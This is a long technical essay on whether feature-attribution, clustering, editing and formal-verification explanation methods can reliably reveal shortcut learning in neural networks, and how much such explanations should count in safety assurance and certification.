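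The team used one type of network and each method's default settings, so other combinations may do better. The results still count against the criterion suggested earlier for the stop-sign detector, that most of the attribution should fall inside the sign's outline. A stop sign is bright red with white letters and sharp edges, so the heat map could highlight it even if the detector mainly responded to the junction.

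The ventilator network uses tabular data, which have no edges or watermarks, so these figures do not apply to it directly. However, the network's DeepLIFT scores depended on how the team had scaled each feature, and the colour reversal exposed the same weakness.

### Randomising the network

Heat maps may reflect the picture more than the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing this by replacing a network's learned parameters with random ones and drawing the map again. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. For a model *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, an explanation based on slopes is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it changes whenever the parameters do. A companion test retrains the network on shuffled labels, which should also change the map.

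According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, the explanations from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the model's parameters or training data. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to randomisation. For Integrated Gradients on one image network, the correlation between the original and new maps fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

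*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the pictures. Its tests used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network. This is evidence that attributions can reveal what a network uses, at least when the network needs only one of the objects. The watermark was a harder case because it was an extra clue alongside the animal.

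An explanation method can pass the randomisation test and still be wrong. Suppose a faulty method swaps the scores in the linear example and reports (*w*₂, *w*₁). Its output changes with the parameters, so it passes, but it is wrong about both features. Integrated Gradients also responds to randomisation, yet it hardly distinguished Clark and colleagues' networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it says that low similarity after randomisation suggests its maps show what the model really sees.

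### Searching for a shortcut nobody has named

In the cat and dog experiment, the researchers knew what the shortcut was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the more realistic case in which the user does not. They planted artefacts in training data, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tested feature attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples. All three were ineffective when the artefact was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also produced false alarms for models that used no artefact.

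This finding weakens premise 5 as well as premise 3. A heat map cannot single out a blur that covers the whole background, so a reviewer may see nothing odd even if the scores are correct. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective, and proposed measuring this by comparing the explanations of models with and without a shortcut. An engineer auditing a single model has no shortcut-free version to compare it with unless someone trains one.

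Repeating the work with SpRAy, the clustering method behind the 2019 discovery, has also been difficult. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied it to nine versions of five image datasets with known shortcuts. Most versions had only 1,000 training and validation images, and the shortcut pointed to the wrong class in as few as ten of them. In one version, 98% of the images of healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the images of breast cancer came from another. A network trained on this version scored 99% on validation images with the same pattern but 55% on a balanced test.

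SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine versions. It worked almost perfectly on synthetic squares with light and dark backgrounds, but much worse on pictures of smiling and unsmiling faces, where the shortcut was again a watermark. It placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, and only six of them belonged there. In other data it grouped pictures by a black bar or by background colour and missed the shortcut the team had planted. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the team drew most of the groups by hand, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have done so.

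The face data were harder than the 2019 pictures because every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The black bar and the background colour may also have been real coincidences in the data that a developer would want to know about. SpRAy can therefore suggest features the model may be wrongly relying on, but failing to find any is weak evidence that the model has no such problem.

Explanations did better at repair. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation alters each picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If it has not, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data stood in for the human teacher. The method gave the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions, and raised that average from 51% to 80% on one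 set of faces. It had no effect on one of the tissue datasets. These explanations have an advantage over heat maps because each altered picture has been shown to change the network's prediction.

### When methods disagree

Reviewers might hope to catch a misleading explanation by comparing several methods, and the methods do disagree. After Clark and colleagues reversed the colours, one version of LRP gave the watermark more importance than the same area without it, and the other version gave it less. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared TCAV, an established method that scores concepts such as "smiling", with the change in output when they masked the concept in the picture. The rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.32 across six combinations of network and dataset.

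Disagreement between two methods does not show which is wrong, if either is, and agreement is not much more informative. With the original colours, all five methods highlighted the watermark in networks that had not learned the shortcut, so five matching heat maps could have led a team to reject a sound model. Developers can also manipulate explanations to conceal what a model relies on.

### Comparing networks across a whole dataset

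In Clark and colleagues' experiment, all five methods gave the watermark more importance in the class-linked networks than in the balanced ones. The difference was tiny but far too consistent to be chance. Comparing heat maps across many pictures can reveal a difference that no single map shows.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* bases a test, called OSCAR, on this idea. In one example, a network learned to recognise blond hair from pictures of 4,975 blond women and 25 blond men, with the numbers reversed for other hair colours. The test needs two more networks, one trained for the same task on more balanced data and one trained to predict gender. To profile each network, OSCAR divides each picture into regions, ranks them by attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over all the test pictures.

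Let *e*_test and *e*_gender be what remains of the tested network's profile and the gender network's profile after a regression on the balanced network's profile. OSCAR calculates the partial correlation

*ρ* = Corr(*e*_test, *e*_gender).

A high value means that the tested network differs from the balanced one by focusing on the same parts of the picture as the gender network. Because conspicuous edges affect all three networks on the same pictures, much of the edges' influence should cancel out.

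For faces, chest X-rays and brain scans with strong shortcuts, *ρ* was between 0.76 and 0.97. As the developers added more counterexamples to the training data, *ρ* fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict gender about equally well from the internal activity of the biased and the balanced face networks, so the presence of gender information did not show that a network relied on it.

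The team also used the regions OSCAR identified to adjust the networks. For one face network, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%, while the same adjustment with shuffled regions left it at 21% on average. This is good evidence that the map marked something the network used. The gains on X-rays were small or absent.

OSCAR needs labels for a specific attribute suspected of causing bias, aligned images, and attributions that are at least partly sound. Its significance test shuffles regions as if they were independent, although neighbouring parts of a smooth heat map tend to have similar ranks, so its *p*-values are probably too small. Measuring accuracy by subgroup would reveal the same bias more simply, but OSCAR also shows where in the image the bias comes from.

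### Removing the suspected shortcut

An engineer with a suspect can also remove it and run the model again. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text. Their main example is a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes each as a rule that software can check. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data keep the patterns linked to a label. Another language model then edits the pattern out of real examples while preserving the meaning, and the pipeline measures

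*Δp* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text).

The pipeline confirms a shortcut if the probability falls by more than a set margin and the fall is statistically significant. Of ten patterns linked to a label, it confirmed nine for the model BERT and six for its successor RoBERTa. One unconfirmed pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it. For film reviews, where words like "wonderful" are legitimate evidence of the reviewer's opinion, the pipeline confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test.

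These results distinguish between a link that exists in the data and one that the model uses, which a heat map failed to do for the watermark. But UNMASK finds only patterns that someone can write as a rule, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or style. Its edits may also change more than the target pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When several patterns occur together, the pipeline removes them all at once, so *Δp* can overstate the effect of each one.

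Editing images is harder because blacking out a region creates a picture unlike any in the training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detects a brain tumour but classifies the scan as healthy when irrelevant parts are masked and the tumour is left visible. Someone relying on a masking test would wrongly conclude that those parts matter. The same problem affects LIME, SHAP and the masked pictures that Tokas and colleagues used as ground truth. Sridhar and colleagues fit a simple linear adjustment to the network's outputs so that its answers on masked inputs match those on complete ones. This takes little computation, but the explanation then describes the adjusted network, and an assurance case would have to justify applying that explanation to the network in use. Replacing a region with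 realistic content avoids some of the distortion.

### Whether the explanation is stable

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, test stability, another property that a good explanation should have. They mask every feature the explanation did not select, then restore a few of them and check whether the prediction stays the same. In one picture, the patches LIME selected were enough for the network to predict "loggerhead sea turtle", but restoring three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

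The stability rate *τ*ᵣ is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a random selection of up to *r* features returns. To estimate it within *ε*, with confidence 1 − *δ*, the team needs

*N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

random selections. For an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, that is 738 runs, whatever the size of the network. By the earlier formula for a clean test result, 299 runs without a change support a stability rate of at least 99%. On image networks, LIME and SHAP were more stable than gradient-based methods, while on a language model the methods differed little.

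An unstable explanation has left out something important, so a low rate is a good reason to reject it. A high rate is little help in detecting shortcuts, because if a watermark alone decides the answer, an explanation consisting of the watermark will be perfectly stable. The test also runs the network on mostly masked inputs, which may cause the distortion that Sridhar and colleagues describe.

### Checks to demand before accepting an attribution

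A team should not use an attribution as evidence about a shortcut in an assurance case until it has tested the attribution method on shortcuts it planted. For the stop-sign detector, the team could add a faint mark to 80% of the training images with a stop sign and 20% of those without one. In a second copy of the data, it would add the mark to half of each group. It would then train several detectors on each copy and confirm that those trained on the first copy do worse on balanced images than those trained on the second. If they don't, they have not learned the shortcut and the test is invalid.

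Reviewers would examine explanations from all the detectors without knowing which is which or what the mark looks like. The detectors from the second copy are needed because without them, Clark and colleagues' heat maps would have seemed to detect the watermark every time. If the reviewers find the shortcut in all 20 affected detectors and report none in 20 unaffected ones, the detection rate is at least 86% and the false-alarm rate at most 14%, each at 95% confidence. With five detectors of each kind, perfect results would show only that the detection rate is at least 55%.

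The result applies to shortcuts like those the team planted. Clark and colleagues warn that visually obvious artificial features make explanation methods look better than they are. The team should therefore include subtle features, such as a slight blur or a change in lightness, and match their brightness and contrast to the surroundings.

The planted tests evaluate the explanation method, and the team still has to check its explanations of the detector it will deploy. These checks take less work, and the limits given are only examples.

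| Check | Example for the stop-sign detector | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the parameters | The rank correlation between old and new heat maps is below 0.2 | Reject the method |
| Change the encoding or baseline | The pass/fail verdict stays the same for each reasonable choice | Justify one choice or withdraw the evidence |
| Restore masked features | At least 95% of random selections leave the detection unchanged | Reject the explanation |
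| Edit each suspected shortcut realistically | Removing the junction changes at most 1% of detections | Treat the shortcut as confirmed and retrain |

The last check tests the detector itself, so its result counts even if the heat maps fail every other test. A method that fails the planted-shortcut test can still help in choosing what to edit, but the assurance case should not cite a clean heat map from it as evidence that the detector has no shortcut.

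## Explanations with mathematical guarantees

Tests with planted shortcuts measure how often an explanation method misleads reviewers. For some individual explanations, engineers can prove that the explanation is true of the model. They use a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that a neural network has a property for every input in a region or to find an input that violates it. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing alone could not cover it.

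### Sets of features that guarantee an output

An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the model's decision for one case. While these features keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take within a stated region. Let *x* be the case and *ε* the furthest that any other feature may move. A set *S* is an abductive explanation if

decision(*x*′) = decision(*x*)

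for every *x*′ that matches *x* on the features in *S* and differs from it by at most *ε* on each of the others. Some researchers call such a set a sufficient or robust explanation.

The set of all features always guarantees the prediction, so researchers look for smaller sets that also do. A set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no set with fewer features provides it. Suppose a model recommends a vasopressor if the patient is in ward A, or if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. For a patient with all three features, the ward alone guarantees the recommendation, and so do low blood pressure and high lactate together. Both sets are minimal, but only the set containing just the ward is minimum.

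The deletion algorithm finds a minimal set. It starts with every feature fixed and frees one at a time. If the verifier proves that the decision still cannot change, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. For this patient, with each feature allowed to take any value, one run looks like this:

| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Can the recommendation change? | Outcome |
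|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Pressure, lactate | No | Ward stays free |
| Pressure | Lactate | Yes, in ward B with normal pressure | Pressure stays fixed |
| Lactate | Pressure | Yes, in ward B with normal lactate | Lactate stays fixed |

Suppose a model recommends a drug to patients with low blood pressure and high lactate, and also to everyone in ward A. For a patient who meets both conditions, the abductive explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the features. If it tests the ward first, it finds that the ward can vary without changing the recommendation, so the explanation is low blood pressure and high lactate. If it tests lactate and blood pressure first, it finds that both can vary, so the explanation is only the ward. Both explanations are correct, but a reviewer who saw only the first would approve of a model that recommends the drug to everyone in ward A. An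 abductive explanation proves that its features are enough for the decision, but not that the model ignores the other features.

The algorithm cannot save time by testing each feature separately and freeing all those that pass, because two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, *FAME*, 2026). Here, changing only the ward or only the pressure leaves the recommendation unchanged, but changing both reverses it.

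### How a verifier reaches its answer

The simplest verifiers pass ranges through the network. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* free between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* fixed at 0.5, its output lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues until it has a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score of the chosen class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the decision cannot change.

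Ranges can be too wide to prove a true property. If a neuron subtracts two values that are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, its output is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs, and split the problem when that is not enough. For example, many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. The verifier can treat the two cases separately, but each split may double the work.

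This verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Practical verifiers therefore have a time limit and sometimes return no answer. If the deletion algorithm keeps a feature fixed whenever the verifier returns no answer, its explanation is still valid but may be larger than necessary.

### Results on larger networks

Verifying a smaller network can save time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave alike and widen the output ranges enough to cover the resulting error, so any proof for the merged network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the software tests the counterexample on the original network. If the decision changes there too, the feature stays fixed; otherwise, the software restores some of the neurons and tries again. For pictures of German traffic signs, this cut the average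 time per explanation from 6.5 to 2.8 hours.

Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for sufficient features by sampling. On each of three datasets, the verifier confirmed that the features were sufficient for at most 25% of images with either method. This test is stricter than what sampling methods aim for, which is a set of features that nearly always preserves the decision. Still, a team that cited one of these sets as a guarantee would usually have been wrong.

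De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use the unanswered queries. Their method puts features with no answer in a separate group and lets them keep varying while it tests the others, which makes a change of decision easier to find. They tried it on a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, trained to be provably robust. Averaged over only three images of handwritten digits, the standard approach took about four hours per image and fixed 452 of the 784 pixels, all because the verifier ran out of time. The new method took 74 minutes and fixed 457, but for 207 of them it found an input that changed the decision.

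FAME frees features in batches. It calculates the most that each feature could reduce the chosen class's lead over its rivals. If the lead is 10 and three features could reduce it by at most 2, 3 and 7, FAME can free the first two together, because they could reduce the lead by at most 5. It cannot free all three, because they could reduce it by up to 12. It then recalculates the limits and tries to free more.

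Boumazouza and colleagues applied FAME to a ResNet, a network in which some layers' inputs skip those layers and rejoin the signal later. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. One round of FAME freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476. The paper reports that the full procedure freed 241, although it should free at least as many as the repeated rounds, and does not explain the difference. By either count, the explanation contains more than half of the pixels, and nobody has proved it minimal.

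| Method | Network and images | Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging neurons | 1,400 neurons, digits | 0.01 | 153 of 784 | 95 seconds |
| Separating unanswered queries | 230,000 neurons, digits | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| Separating unanswered queries | 230,000 neurons, small colour photographs | 0.063 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |
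| FAME | Seven-layer ResNet, small colour photographs | 0.008 | 548 or 783 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |

### Bounds on exact Shapley values

Verifiers can also bound feature attributions. A Shapley value is a weighted average of what a feature adds to each group of other features. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, calculate bounds for many groups at once instead of evaluating them one by one. Suppose a model has features *a*, *b* and *c*, and the verifier proves that *a* adds between 0 and 1 to every group. Its score must then also lie between 0 and 1. The method next separates the groups without *b* from those with *b*, and each half has a weight of ½. If *a* adds exactly 0.2 to the first half and between 0.6 and 0.8 to the second, then

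½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4 ≤ *φ*ₐ ≤ 0.5 = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8.

More splits narrow the bounds until they meet at the exact value.

On small networks for tabular data, the method found exact values for up to 25 features, in a median of 316 seconds. The best existing exact program ran out of memory above 20 features. With 60 features, the new method took 13 seconds to bound every score to within 10% of the network's output. Bounds this wide can identify a dominant feature but cannot rank the others, because each of the 60 features would get only 1.7% if they shared the output equally. For three datasets with 28 to 58 features, the method found no tight bounds.

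A lower bound above zero on the score for gender would prove, without sampling error, that the model uses gender. However, exact values still depend on SHAP's assumptions about what it means to remove a feature, and a score of zero does not show that the model ignores that feature.

### What a proof adds to an assurance case

The AMLAS pattern for verification has a place for formal proofs, where a team can use an abductive explanation but not a heat map. The claim might be "With the sign's pixels fixed, no change of up to 0.01 in any other pixel alters this detection". The evidence is the verifier's output, and the context gives the region and the exact version of the network. If the vehicle's hardware stores the parameters at lower precision, the team has to repeat the proof for that version. An assessor can rerun the proof with a different verifier and check a counterexample by running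 the network once.

Checking this claim takes one query instead of one for every pixel, because the engineers chose the fixed features themselves. The result is directly relevant to the requirement that the background must not matter. Similarly, to check whether the prediction for one patient relies on the ward, they can fix every feature except the ward.

Proof also provides the lower bound that was missing from the ventilator example, where counterfactuals gave only an upper bound on the change needed to reverse a decision. If the verifier proves that the decision holds with every feature free to move by *ε*, then

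*d*\*(*x*) > *ε*,

where *d*\*(*x*) is the smallest change that reverses the decision, measured by the feature that moves most. If the proof succeeds at 0.03 and the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.05, the true distance is more than 0.03 and at most 0.05.

Engineers would need 25 queries to show that no single feature could reverse the ventilator network's prediction for a patient, with each query letting one feature vary over its whole range. They would need 12,650 queries to rule out every change to four or fewer features, one for each set of four. At a second each, these would take about three and a half hours. Unlike a search over ten values per feature, they would leave no gaps between the values. If the developers coded a category such as the ventilator mode as several yes/no columns, the verifier may return a counterexample in which the patient is partly in two modes at once,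 so it is simpler to run the network on each mode separately.

### Small regions, single cases and unreadable sets

Most of the proofs cover very small changes to the input. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels, which are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Bassan and colleagues allowed changes of only 0.001 for one network because the network was not very robust. Changes that small cannot produce another picture that an ordinary image file could store.

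For traffic signs the limit was 0.01, or about two brightness levels. The algorithm freed the red circle around one sign. The proof shows that making the circle's pixels slightly lighter or darker would not change the decision, but painting the circle blue still might. It therefore does not support Bassan and colleagues' suggestion that the circle is not very important to the network. For the same reason, a proof about faint changes to the background cannot show that a stop-sign detector would work without a junction there.

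Larger regions make the claim stronger but the explanation less useful. For handwritten digits, raising the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219. An explanation can also be empty, if the decision holds with every feature free. An empty explanation is good evidence of robustness within the region, but it does not show which features the network uses.

Each proof also covers the neighbourhood of only one input. Proofs for 300 randomly chosen patients still support only a statistical claim about the operating domain, so premise 4 needs the same evidence as before. Computing many explanations may not be feasible. A high-definition video frame has about two million pixels, and at one second per pixel the deletion algorithm would need 24 days to explain it. The networks in these studies are far smaller than many in commercial use.

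Reviewers may struggle to interpret the result, because a minimal set can consist of hundreds of scattered pixels. Its size also depends on the order in which the algorithm frees pixels. De Palma and colleagues tested four orders on the same small traffic-sign network, and the average explanation size ranged from 352 to 737 pixels. Grouping pixels into regions such as "sign" and "background" makes the claim easier to read but less detailed.

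A proof establishes premise 3 for the statement it covers, but it cannot show that the network uses the right features. If a network recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a verifier might prove that the watermark's pixels alone guarantee the answer "horse" within the region. A reviewer would still have to recognise those pixels as a watermark and reject the network.

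## How much confidence an explanation should add

Premise 5, that reviewers would notice a violation if an explanation showed one, depends on people, so no verifier can prove it. How often reviewers make mistakes determines how much their approval should raise confidence, and a team can calculate the increase with Bayes' rule.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Suppose a team puts the chance that its model is flawed at *p* before anyone looks at the explanations. Reviewers then accept a share *a* of sound models and a share *b* of flawed ones. If they accept this model, the chance that it is flawed becomes

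P(flawed | accepted) = *pb* / [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* = 20%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 60%. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. The reviewers accept 120 of the flawed models and 720 of the sound ones, so 120 of the 840 accepted models, or about 14%, are flawed. The table compares this result with those for better and worse reviewers, whose figures are also invented.

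| Sound models accepted | Flawed models accepted | Chance of a flaw after acceptance | Chance of a flaw after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 69% |

Reviewers' approval is weak evidence that a model is sound unless they would usually have rejected a flawed one. In the first row, flawed models get explanations that look just as good as those of sound models, so approval does not change the chance that the model is sound.

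Asking more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers from the second row err independently and all accept, the chance of a flaw falls to about 7%. But it stays at 14% if all three miss the flaw for the same reason, such as a heat map that cannot show a blurred background. If the model has already passed its tests, *b* should describe the flaws those tests miss, because reviewers who spot only flaws that testing would have caught add almost no confidence.

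A team can estimate *a* and *b* with the planted-shortcut test described earlier. If the test gives a perfect result on 20 affected and 20 unaffected detectors, then at the 95% confidence limits calculated there, acceptance lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 4%. With a perfect result on only five detectors of each kind, acceptance lowers it to about 17%.

### How well reviewers spot flawed models

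Most experiments with people have measured ratings or diagnostic accuracy rather than *a* and *b* directly, but they still give good reason to doubt that *b* is low.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models that recognise dog breeds. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants said that the flawed model's heat maps did not highlight the part they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Premise 5 therefore requires reviewers to act on a violation as well as notice it. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but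 mainly because its predictions were wrong, which an ordinary test would also have shown.

In their 2022 study of unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings on the same scale.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
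|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept scores made participants less willing to recommend the flawed model. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants clearly rejected the model only when they had both a warning and the concept scores. A warning is realistic if the safety team already suspects a particular shortcut, but then the team can also test for that shortcut directly.

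Explanations did not reliably help medical experts resist a biased model in a randomised trial of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure, and without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when they also saw image explanations. The difference of 2.3 points could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. However, the trial measured diagnoses, and clinicians with a patient to diagnose may be less alert to a faulty model than reviewers whose only job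 is to find one.

Explanations add little for sound models either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy, but these ratings do not show that they could tell a good model from a bad one.

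One reason is that wrong predictions can have perfectly sensible explanations. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how plausible each heat map was by

*E* = (share of attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers),

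so attribution spread evenly over the picture gives *E* = 1. Between 47% and 66% of the diseases the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and site. For one network, the typical *E* was between 1.55 and 1.67 for correct reports and false alarms alike. The researchers explain that a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence for the disease, and that this evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a correct report.

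Adding *E* to the network's own confidence raised the area under the ROC curve for detecting errors by at most 0.011. Among this network's reports in Hanoi, keeping the half with the higher confidence reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the more plausible heat maps reduced it only to 50%. At the training hospital, choosing by plausibility slightly increased the share of false alarms. Radiologists, who did not take part, might notice more than whether a heat map falls inside the chest. The experiment also concerned individual errors, which even a sound model makes.

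Explanations can even make reviewers less critical. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts a pass for everyone. All 83 participants, who were crowd workers rather than experts, saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's decisions. Some also saw its accuracy, charts of the candidate's scores and details of similar candidates. This information was correct but did not reveal the rule. Those who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Of the 28 who saw the least, 12 noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups, but nobody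 in any group worked out the full rule.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model. A manufacturer could make the same choice, since it usually decides which explanations to submit. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed through a study with domain experts that misleading explanations can lead people to trust a problematic model. They also warn that even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may hide its biases. An assessor should therefore choose the explanation method, or at least approve it before the manufacturer produces any results.

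### Why an explanation is often stronger evidence against a model

In the second row of the Bayes table, acceptance lowers the chance of a flaw by only six percentage points, while rejection raises it by 30. Acceptance multiplies the odds of a flaw by *b*/*a*, here 2/3, and rejection multiplies them by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*), here 4. Rejection is the stronger evidence whenever *a* + *b* is more than 100%, that is, whenever reviewers are inclined to accept.

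The claim that a detector never relies on junctions covers every image in the operating domain, so one confirmed counterexample refutes it, but 300 explanations that show no such reliance do not prove it. Delzer and Bender note that explanations have repeatedly exposed hidden faults in accurate models. For example, a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals.

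A rejection still needs checking, because half of the rejected models in the same row of the table are sound. Heat maps have also highlighted watermarks in networks that had not learned to use them as shortcuts. Engineers should therefore test a reviewer's suspicion by editing the suspected shortcut out of the images and running the detector again.

### How much weight certification should give explanations

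Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". Tests support claims about the conditions tested, and rare events such as structural failures provide few test cases. If an explanation shows that a model has learned the real mechanism, engineers have a reason to expect it to work in new conditions. Vinuesa and colleagues propose checking explanations against known physics, watching how they change as conditions become extreme, and treating inconsistent attributions as a sign of uncertainty. These records would also help investigators decide who is liable after a failure.

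This approach is most convincing when there is an independent law to check against. A model of airflow has to respect the conservation of energy, but no comparable law determines which features should matter when a patient comes off a ventilator. The second check also did poorly in a test by Chapagai and colleagues. Heat maps changed between hospitals, but the changes did not show whether the decisions had become less reliable. Vinuesa and colleagues accept that explanations can give a false sense of understanding and must themselves be validated. They propose a framework but have not yet used it to certify a system.

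A more modest position treats explanations as one kind of evidence among several. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) divides the evidence for a learned component into four categories: measured failure rates, analysis of the model's weaknesses, safeguards during operation, and design measures. Explanations belong to the second category, alongside robustness tests. Burton warns that they may not measure anything that leads to errors, but they can strengthen other analyses, for instance by suggesting why a detector failed on certain images. No category is normally enough on its own. The ventilator researchers reached a similar view of their own explanations, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists evidence about a model's mechanisms as only one of seven families of evidence.

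Some experts see explanations mainly as a development tool. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in early 2024 and found two main groups. One group expected explanations to have little influence on certification, because regulators can set performance thresholds instead or because explanations of complex models can never be robust and complete enough. The other group, which included many who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations have helped to find such defects early. Even this group considered explanations a small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal proofs. The interviewees also described projects that failed because the intended users could not understand the explanations or had no time for them. The researchers recruited the experts from their own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland,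 so we can learn from the interviews which arguments specialists find persuasive, but not how common each view is.

Two of the interviewees with the most certification experience raised a more basic problem. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard, but they assume that the evidence is correct, and no process exists for checking this. This is risky for explanations because a manufacturer can submit a wrong one in good faith. In terms of Bayes' rule, a certifier who accepts every explanation in the right format has *a* = *b* = 100%, so the approval adds no confidence. Fresz and colleagues ask whether manufacturers should guarantee that their explanations are correct, or whether certifiers should learn to examine how manufacturers produced them. They consider such a guarantee hardly possible at present. Results from planted shortcuts would give certifiers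 something concrete to examine.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, especially for tabular data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately.

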